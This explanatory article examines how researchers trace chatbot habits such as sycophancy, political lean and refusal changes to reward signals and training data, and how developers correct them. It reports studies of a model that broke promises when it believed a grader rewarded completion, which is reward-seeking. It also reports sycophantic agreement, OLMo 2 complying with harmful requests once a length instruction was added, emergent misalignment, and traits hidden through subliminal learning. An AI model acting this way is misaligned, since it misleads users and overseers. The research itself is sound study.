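Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

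### Words and values

Mentions of goblins were easier to trace largely because software can count them. Investigators can sort millions of outputs by whether they contain the word, then compare the two groups' scores. They still needed some judgement, since most mentions of frogs in the GPT-5.5 data were legitimate.

Nobody can count sycophancy this way, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. Wu and colleagues point out that measuring it requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation called for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader from a language model, which first judges whether the user's claim is sound and then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. That is good for a judgement of this kind, but if the errors lean one way, they could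 hide a shift of a few points or create a false one.

In human preference labels, the more validating answer won more often, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the simple claim that labellers teach models to flatter. Worryingly, though, the margin on Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, the margin for such claims was −2.3. Thumbs-up ratings are closer to Chatbot Arena's public votes, but Bhattacharjee's team didn't test them or train models on any of these labels.

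In both cases, OpenAI traced the behaviour to a reward signal but no further. Neither account identifies a label, a labeller or an instruction behind the behaviour, and the user ratings involved no labeller instructions.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) got a little further with a controlled experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this signal (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a test with real users, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The model's tone also became more positive and bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

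Optimising too hard for hearts also made the model keep adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly, so the reward model probably learned that farewells earn hearts. This links the habit to a pattern in the ratings, but not to particular ratings.

### Logs for repeating the work

An investigator who wanted to follow a habit back to a reward signal would need most of these records:

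| Log | Use |
|---|---|
| Dated samples of answers from the released product, with the exact model version | To measure the habit and find out when it began |
| The system prompt, personality and any user profile behind each sampled answer | To see where the habit clusters, and whether memory plays a part |
| Answers written during reinforcement learning, with the task and training step | To compare answers to the same task and follow the habit's growth |
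| Every reward signal's score for each answer, and the signal's weight | To calculate each signal's contribution |
| How each signal was made, including the judge's prompt or the labels and their instructions | To find out why it favoured the habit |
| The model, prompt and training run behind each demonstration | To detect a loop from rewarded answers to later training data |
| Every change in an update, with test results and testers' objections | To see which changes coincided and which warnings the company overruled |

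The first row includes the exact version because companies can swap a model without renaming it. Wu and colleagues note that the Chinese company Xiaomi did this in September 2026, when it made MiMo-V2.6-Pro less repetitive. The separate scores in the fourth row are easy to lose because training requires only their total. A developer can recalculate them if it has kept the answers and the old reward models.

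OpenAI must have had many of these records in the goblin case, since it compared scores on the same tasks and tracked mentions of goblins through training. It isn't public which of these records existed for GPT-4o.

Developers could also watch for such habits while a model is still in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. But training logs mostly show correlations, and the firmer test is to train the model again with the suspected signal weakened or removed. As an example of the computing this can take, one round of reinforcement learning for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model used 256 high-end Nvidia chips for one to two days.

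## Tracing a behaviour to individual training examples

OpenAI traced the goblins only as far as a reward signal. The strongest evidence that particular training examples cause a habit comes from retraining. The investigator removes or changes the suspected examples, trains the model again from the same starting point, and measures how much the habit changes. By this standard, a larger change means the examples contributed more to the habit.

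### What a single label can do

Suppose again that labellers compare 1,000 pairs of equally good answers and prefer the hedged answer in 600 of them. The table shows how several changes to the labels would affect the reward gap. The last column assumes, as before, that the model hedges in 10% of answers before reinforcement learning and that β is 0.1.

| Change to the labels | For and against hedging | Reward gap | Answers that hedge after training |
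|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600–400 | 0.405 | 86.5% |
| Delete one label for hedging | 599–400 | 0.404 | 86.3% |
| Delete 200 labels for hedging | 400–400 | 0 | 10% |
| Swap 100 labels for hedging | 500–500 | 0 | 10% |
| Delete 200 labels at random | about 480–320 | about 0.405 | about 86.5% |

No single label passes the retraining test. Deleting one changes the rate of hedging by 0.2 percentage points, which is probably less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. But deleting any 200 of the 600 labels removes the whole effect, so it makes no sense to ask which 200 caused the hedging. Swapping 100 labels has the same effect as deleting 200, because each swap subtracts one label from one side and adds one to the other.

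A retraining test can also miss a real cause. An investigator who found and deleted only 50 of the labels for hedging would still see hedging in about 73% of answers. The last row shows why the test needs a control in which the investigator deletes the same number of examples at random. Without one, the investigator can't tell whether a change came from losing those particular examples or from training on less data.

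### Estimating the effect without retraining

Testing 1,000 labels one at a time would take 1,000 training runs, so researchers look for estimates. The classical one is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give it as

influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, θ is the trained model's weights, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a hedged answer. The training penalty on z is L(z, θ). The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total penalty curves around the trained weights.

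The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last term is how strongly the example pulls on each weight. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts that pull into how far the weights move, since they move further where the penalty is flat. The first term converts that movement into a change in behaviour. A positive result means that counting the example slightly more in training would strengthen the behaviour.

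The hedging example has only one weight, the reward gap. A label for hedging has a gradient of −0.4, and the curvature is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 240. The label's influence on the gap is 0.4/240, or about 0.0017, which matches the effect of deleting it. All 600 labels for hedging have this same influence score, so ranking them by score can't distinguish between them. Multiplying the score by 200 predicts that deleting 200 of them would lower the gap by 0.33, but the actual drop would be 0.405. The prediction is too low because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and each deletion lowers the gap slightly more than the one before.

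For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers either approximate it, often with EK-FAC, or leave it out and check whether the gradients of the training example and the behaviour point the same way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that gradients over weights are a poor signal in any case, because the effect of one example is spread across billions of weights. They hid harmful examples in a fine-tuning set for Llama 2 and looked at the ten examples that each method ranked highest. The planted examples made up 0.1% of these for influence functions and 99.6% for a method based on the model's internal activations.

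Activation probes take this approach further. A researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a behaviour, then scores each training example by how far it points in that direction. Kowal and colleagues show that such probes are simplified influence functions. If one treats the curvature as equal in all directions and ignores how activations depend on the weights, the formula reduces to roughly

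v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

where v is the direction for the behaviour and a is the average activation over an answer. Dropping the second term gives a still simpler probe. On 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, the version with both terms took 142 and the simplest took 57.

The faster methods work less well when the training data looks nothing like the behaviour. Training on narrow bad data, such as wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, can make a model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The simplest probe sometimes failed completely to trace this malice to the wrong solutions.

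An AI judge can also rank the examples by reading each one and scoring how likely it is to encourage the behaviour. This requires no access to the model's weights, but the judge is likely to miss an example whose connection to the behaviour isn't visible in the text.

All these methods rank training examples, but researchers still need to test the rankings by retraining the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly predicted the effect of removing or reweighting examples.

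### The extra step through a reward model

Influence functions apply most directly to SFT and DPO, where the examples are used to update the chatbot's own weights. When a developer trains a separate reward model, a label affects the chatbot only through that model's scores for new answers, and those answers change during training. To measure a label's effect on the chatbot, an investigator would have to retrain both the reward model and the chatbot.

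Most methods cover only one part of the path from labels to behaviour. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) estimates how labels affect a reward model and uses those estimates to filter out noisy labels. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) estimates how the answers sampled during PPO training affect the policy, but does not trace that effect back to the labels behind the reward.

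It is hard to trace a behaviour even to the sampled answers that caused it. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a small Qwen model by giving extra reward, under a fixed rule, to some early answers that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". After training, the model tended to use the word when a prompt contained "frobnitz". The rewarded answers were known to cause the habit because, in a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without them reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

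Gradient methods found the training steps with rewarded answers more than four times as often as chance would. But ranking the steps by gradient size, which ignores the habit, worked about as well. The results for individual answers changed between runs with identical settings, and even when Nautiyal sampled new answers from the same model.

### A harmful habit traced in OLMo 2

The clearest success so far involves DPO, which uses no separate reward model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, investigates a behaviour that appeared in the open model OLMo 2 7B without anyone planting it. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but when the user added "(no more than 50 words)", it complied in 95% of attempts. Adding a formatting instruction to other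 harmful requests had a similar effect, which was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

To build a probe, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that the SFT model did not comply with and that the DPO model complied with only when there was a formatting instruction. For each request, they subtracted the activations for the SFT model's answer from those for the DPO model's answer, then averaged the differences to get the probe. Adding the probe to the SFT model's activations made that model comply too, but again mainly when there was a formatting instruction. This suggests that the probe had captured compliance triggered by formatting instructions, not harmful compliance in general.

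They then represented each training pair in the same way, by subtracting the losing answer's activations from the winning answer's, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe's direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the winning answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the losing one refused. One such request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

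The researchers changed the data in three ways and reran DPO from the SFT model each time. They measured the effect by having GPT-5-mini score the harmfulness of 100 answers to each of 120 real user prompts.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals, and a small drop in mathematics |
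| Drop every pair with an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No clear change in mathematics |

The last change was possible because the dataset recorded which model had written each answer. The researchers looked for the models whose winning answers appeared most often among the top-ranked pairs. Different ranking methods produced different sets of four models, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe. This change probably removed much more data than the first, which removed 8% of the pairs. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include an answer from at least one of any given four models.

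Goodfire compared the probe with random removal and with two other ways of ranking pairs. LESS is a gradient-based method, while GPT-5-mini scored how much more toxic the winning answer was than the losing one. All three rankings reduced the habit. The probe did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two rankings did better at the smallest removal.

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking all the pairs |
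|---|---|
| Probe | About $30 (12 hours on an H100 chip) |
| LESS | About $320 (128 hours on an H100 chip) |
| AI judge | About $500 |

The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which required sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instruction, from both models. GPT-5-mini then had to score all of these answers, about 3.2 million in total. The comparison with LESS is fair because LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the AI judge needed none of this preparation.

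These labels came from GPT-4o, not people. It graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the winner, and a random one of the rest became the loser. If the rubric gave points for following the user's formatting instructions, a compliant answer could have outscored a refusal for that reason. The researchers call many of the top-ranked pairs mislabelled, but GPT-4o may have applied its rubric correctly.

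Some evidence also comes from human data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on OASST1, a set of volunteer-written demonstrations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for malicious answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that a simple probe ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. The closest tests of human preference labels, such as one in which Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 labels from LMArena, examine only the reward model.

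### Habits that survived filtering in OLMo 3

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe trying similar methods on demonstrations, with much less success. They started from OLMo 3 7B before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's SFT data. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

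The researchers chose seven habits that seemed to appear during this training: using bold text, presenting two sides, referring to ethical theories, leaning liberal, leaning towards the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the training examples for each habit using EK-FAC, probes, activation comparisons and an AI judge. They then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and scored its answers to 100 questions per habit.

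For most habits, removing the top-ranked examples reduced the habit no more than removing the same number at random. The liberal lean, two-sided framing and validation of feelings all persisted. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model validate feelings any less. For two-sided framing, the team also removed increasing amounts of the data in stages, and removing the examples chosen by the AI judge never worked better than removing examples at random.

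Removing the examples picked by one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that training run had barely turned the model into an assistant. Removing the examples picked by the probe or the judge clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusal.

The researchers also trained the model on coding problems alone. It still developed a liberal lean and two-sided framing. Bold text and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusals didn't increase. Refusals came back when the researchers added the examples ranked highest for refusal. This supports the view that specific examples taught the model to refuse.

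The team even deleted every marker for bold text from the training data, but the share of the model's answers that used bold text stayed the same.

The methods worked on a control with a known cause. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones. They then used each method to pick 6,000 examples to remove.

| How the examples were picked | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
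|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation comparison but reduced the misalignment less, so some risky examples must contribute more to it than others. The control is easier than the real task, because half the data was openly bad and nothing else in the mixture taught the same behaviour.

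The experiment's scale limits what it shows. On a test of whether answers were usable and in the role of an assistant, the reduced model scored positively 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3. The measurements of some habits may therefore partly reflect whether the model was acting as a chatbot at all. Training on all the data without LoRA could give different results. The study also used demonstrations, so it doesn't show that tracing would fail for preference labels.

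The share of data removed doesn't explain why the OLMo 2 study succeeded, since 8% was enough there. There are four other possible explanations.

### Causes spread over many examples

A habit can come from a slight bias in almost every example, as in the hedging case. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a clear instance in OLMo 3's AI-generated preference data. They asked models factual questions and, when a model answered correctly, had the user object. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

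Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and none of those 11 had a winning answer that gave in to a false objection, so no pair openly taught the behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's method barely reduced it.

The cause was in how the developers had made the pairs. For about half of them, a large Qwen model wrote every winning answer and a very small one wrote every losing answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. When one model C writes all the winners and another model R writes all the losers, the reward that best explains the labels is

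r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. DPO therefore pushes the new model towards whatever C does more often than R, including on subjects that never come up in the pairs. In this case the implied reward for giving in is about log 22.5, or 3.1.

Blank and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of source models. The log ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training only on the pairs from the large and small Qwen models gave a rate of 35%. Reversing all of those labels reduced it to 0.6%, well below the rate before DPO.

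So the data clearly caused the habit, but no small set of pairs did. Testing the source of the answers revealed the cause, which retraining tests on individual pairs would have missed. The results for the four source models in the OLMo 2 study also support testing by source. An investigator who knows which model wrote each answer can test a few groups instead of hundreds of thousands of pairs.

Removing individual examples can also have side effects, because one example often teaches several things. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) estimated how each of 200 demonstrations affected features linked to refusal in a small Llama model. Many demonstrations mainly affected features they were not meant to change. Retraining without them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the estimates relied on a simplified model of refusal that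 was right only 69.6% of the time on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Always guessing the more common answer would score 68%.

### Habits the model already had

Rosser and Lee lean towards a different explanation for OLMo 3. Before SFT, the model had gone through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens that included instructions, answers and worked reasoning. It may have learned an assistant character during this stage, including the character's political slant and two-sided framing. SFT would then only make the model adopt that character more consistently, and almost any examples of an assistant answering questions could do that.

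The coding-only run fits this explanation well, as do two checks on the mid-trained model without any SFT. In one, the researchers started the model's reasoning with "Okay", as the model itself often did. In the other, they counted only the answers that passed their test of acting as an assistant. For some habits, these checks closed the whole gap between the mid-trained model and the one after SFT, but a reasonable gap remained for bold text, refusals and validation of feelings. Starting with "Okay" did not increase refusals.

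In another test, the mid-trained model continued answers from the released OLMo 3 that had been cut off just before a habit appeared. The results suggested that the mid-trained model already had most of the habits, but that SFT had taught it to refuse and to validate feelings. Filtering could remove refusal but not validation, though SFT apparently taught both, so a habit's presence before SFT doesn't explain every case where filtering failed.

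The team also repeated some of the tests on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on that version, particularly for validation of feelings when they removed 10% of the data. This would be expected if mid-training had taught part of the habit. But that version needed four times as much training to act as a coherent assistant, so the two experiments aren't closely matched.

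Preference training has the same problem, because the formula for the best possible policy implies that a habit already in π₀ can survive any change to the labels. The habit in OLMo 2 was easier to trace because the SFT model had refused the requests, so there was a clear change during DPO that the preference pairs could explain.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Training examples can pass on a trait unrelated to their content. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

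The effect has been found with skills as well as favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters and then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student model trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.

Preference labels alone can carry a trait too. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues' *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a neutral student model wrote number sequences and a copy of it judged them. The judge preferred the sequences that became relatively more probable when its prompt said that it loved, for example, cats. DPO on these labels made the student favour cats more, and training on swapped labels made it favour them less. The effect was also clear for lions but weak for pandas. An auditor reading these pairs would see only numbers. However, the researchers calculated the labels from the judge's probabilities,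 and they have only preliminary results for a judge that writes out its choices. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to a judge's scores in reinforcement learning.

There are reasons to doubt that subliminal learning explains OLMo 3. The coding examples would have to contain hidden traces of a liberal lean, and such traces usually affect a student only if it shares a base model with its teacher, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, which raised its rate of naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. Without the system prompt used in training, the rate was 12.9%. When they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

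That last result leaves subliminal learning as a possible cause in the OLMo 3 study, which used LoRA. For several animals, the effect was strongest with LoRA adapters of the same size as Rosser and Lee's. Repeating the coding-only run with full fine-tuning would help test this explanation, as would paraphrasing the coding answers, because *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrasing destroys the hidden signal. If the liberal lean survived both changes, subliminal learning would be an unlikely cause.

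Subliminal learning in its usual form doesn't explain the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied either, because Qwen models wrote the answers and the student was a different model, OLMo. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used a scoring method to pick 25,000 unrelated-looking preference pairs from 740,000 candidates, and those pairs pass on sycophancy between different models. When Blank and colleagues used this method to choose pairs from OLMo 3's data, the pairs produced hardly more sycophancy than random ones, which fits their view that the signal was everywhere in the dataset.

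### A learned tendency to please the grader

Reinforcement learning could produce habits that are even harder to trace. A model might learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. A particular habit could then come from this general strategy and a belief about the grader, and there might be no training example that shows the habit.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for such a strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could complete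 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Before reading any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. An investigator might find broken promises in its training data, but removing them might not change the strategy.

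This is evidence about reward signals in a capability-focused run, not about preference labels. The researchers planted the beliefs themselves and didn't try to trace the habit to training examples. The training that Rosser and Lee examined in the OLMo 3 study included no reinforcement learning, so the model wasn't being rewarded for satisfying a grader. This explanation matters more for commercial models, which get much more reinforcement learning.

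The best explanation for OLMo 3's liberal lean and two-sided framing is that the model already had them. Sycophancy after DPO is best explained by a cause spread across the dataset. The explanation for validation of feelings remains unclear, since SFT seems to have taught it and filtering still failed.

### Attribution methods in late 2026

Recent work has made attribution more reliable where the cause is known to be in the data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 demonstrations of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to 45% of unrelated test questions. For each change to the data, they retrained it 12 times with different initial parameter values and example orders, to average out chance differences between runs.

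Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the result. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores were therefore informative, but the improvement was modest. All of the examples were bad advice, so the model could still learn the habit from those that remained.

Which examples matter also depends on the model. Influence scores from Qwen and Llama models were less useful for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own scores, and for some kinds of advice the rankings from two models were negatively correlated. So an outsider can't rely on an open model as a stand-in for a commercial one. The researchers also couldn't say what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well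 than selecting them by influence score.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven models fine-tuned with demonstrations and similar data. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Different kinds of methods mostly identified different examples as important, and rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on embeddings.

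More than one kind can still be right, because with a cause like the 600 hedging labels, very different lists could all pass a retraining test. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A retraining test is a good check on such claims, but it requires the original data, the model from before that stage of training and enough computing power, and outsiders rarely have all of these for a commercial chatbot.

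## Correcting a model after training

Developers often have to correct a behaviour before anyone knows its cause, because users are already complaining. The table lists five ways to do it, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Correction | Main cost | What it can reach | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | A few hours of staff time | Behaviour the model can already produce, in products that use the prompt | A broad phrase changes answers on other subjects, and the habit remains in the model | Answers jump on the day of the edit, or differ between products |
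| Train on counter-examples | Hundreds or thousands of examples and a short training run | Faults that an example can demonstrate | Later training brings the habit back | The habit's rate rises after the next training stage |
| Remove or reweight a reward signal | Another round of reinforcement learning | Habits that the signal rewards | The signal was also restraining another habit, or the starting model already has the habit | Some other behaviour changes, or nothing does |
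| Relabel and retrain | New judgements on old pairs, plus training | Preferences between answers already in the dataset | The dataset lacks the bad answers that labellers need to mark down | The reward model scores bad answers almost as high as good ones |
| Collect new labels under new instructions | New prompts, answers and labels, plus training | Subjects and answers missing from the old data | The new labellers share the old lean | An audit finds the old pattern in the new labels |

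The order is approximate, since an AI judge can relabel a large dataset cheaply.

### Grok and the system prompt

Elon Musk has complained for years that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, is too "woke". When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", as WUSF (2025) reports.

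A fix that fast suggests a change to the prompt rather than to the training. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describe several prompt changes in 2025.

| Date | Change to Grok's instructions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa without approval | Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the line |
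| By 6 July | xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect" | Grok blamed the left for more political violence since 2016, a question it had declined to answer in May |
| 7 July | A code update brought back deprecated instructions for 16 hours | Grok praised Hitler, and xAI paused its replies |
| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media | Grok said there were only two genders, three days after saying there might be infinitely many |
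| 15 July | xAI again allowed "politically incorrect" answers | This restored a permission that xAI had withdrawn after the Hitler posts |

The New York Times measured the effect of these prompts. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the developer interface, using system prompts from different dates. If the underlying model was the same each time, any difference in its answers came from the prompt.

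FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by 11 July, the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. That is at least 21 answers to the right and about 14 to the left. A phrase such as "politically incorrect" doesn't specify a policy on abortion or taxes, so the model has to interpret it using whatever it learned in training, and the result can be the opposite of what the company wanted.

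The prompt also reached only some users. xAI sold businesses a version without these instructions, called "Unprompted Grok", which gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. So most of the rightward shift in mid-2025 came from the prompt. Any effect of training on Grok's politics by then was too small to make the unprompted version's answers to these questions stand out from those models' answers.

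The explanations for the Hitler posts also concern instructions. xAI blamed the code update, which it said was separate from the underlying language model. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and blamed "a system prompt regression". These accounts are compatible, because the deprecated instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

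Another behaviour that month seems to have come from training. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and tried to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The prompt change was apparently a stopgap until xAI could change the model.

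Much less is known about xAI's training. The company's instructions to its tutors about "woke ideology" suggest that it also tried to change Grok's politics through labels, but the effect of those labels is unknown. TechCrunch's *Grok 4 seems to consult Elon Musk to answer controversial questions* notes that xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe training and safety tests. Experts who spoke to The American Prospect (2025) could say only that Musk was almost certainly using custom RLHF, changing the system prompt, or both.

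### Musk's explanation and the size of the correction

Musk blames the training text. He wrote in a post of 13 July 2025, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, that the internet has far more left-wing than right-wing rubbish and "not much in the middle". According to TechCentral, he had earlier told the psychologist Jordan Peterson that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense".

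The policy formula shows why such an imbalance would be hard to correct. Even-handed labels would leave a lean in the starting model unchanged, and labels that overcorrect slightly can replace it with the opposite lean. Suppose that before reinforcement learning a model supports rent control in nine answers out of ten and opposes it in the tenth. With β at 0.1, the labels would have to favour opposition about 55.5% of the time to produce an even split. If they favoured opposition 60% of the time, the model would oppose rent control in 86.5% of its answers.

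This supports only part of Musk's explanation. Pretraining text can give a model a political slant, but the liberal lean that Rosser and Lee found in OLMo 3 may have come from mid-training rather than raw internet text. The similarity between unprompted Grok and its rivals is not conclusive either, since the companies may use similar post-training as well as similar text.

### Grok's politics in 2026

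*The Washington Post* tested several chatbots in June 2026. It asked for answers of 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* give these figures for answers with only a left-leaning position:

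| Model | Only left-leaning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's chatbot | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |

Grok also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test. But the gap between Grok and Claude on left-only answers is probably a single question. The test had about 30 questions, since GPT-5.5's one purely right-leaning answer made up 3% of its total. The result for Gab, a social network popular with the far right, suggests that xAI isn't the only company that finds left-leaning answers hard to remove.

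A test of voting advice four months later had very different results. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races, and told them not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. OpenAI objected that the developer interface doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

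Much of Grok's lean in this test may have come from its web searches. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of its answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found signs of additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. A company could therefore change its chatbot's voting advice by changing the search results or hidden instructions, without retraining the model.

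The two results don't show that Grok moved right between June and October, because one test scored arguments about policy and the other made a newer model with web search choose between candidates.

### Training on counter-examples

A small set of counter-examples can change the model itself. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such corrections last. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. One answer suggested that a bored user take expired medicine. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from a pool of 500 AI-generated safety examples, and the rate fell to 3.8%.

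Retraining the corrected model on insecure code raised the rate to 7.2% after 2,000 examples and 14.8% after 18,000. A developer may repeat the original mistake without noticing, as happened when examples with goblins got into the training data for GPT-5.5.

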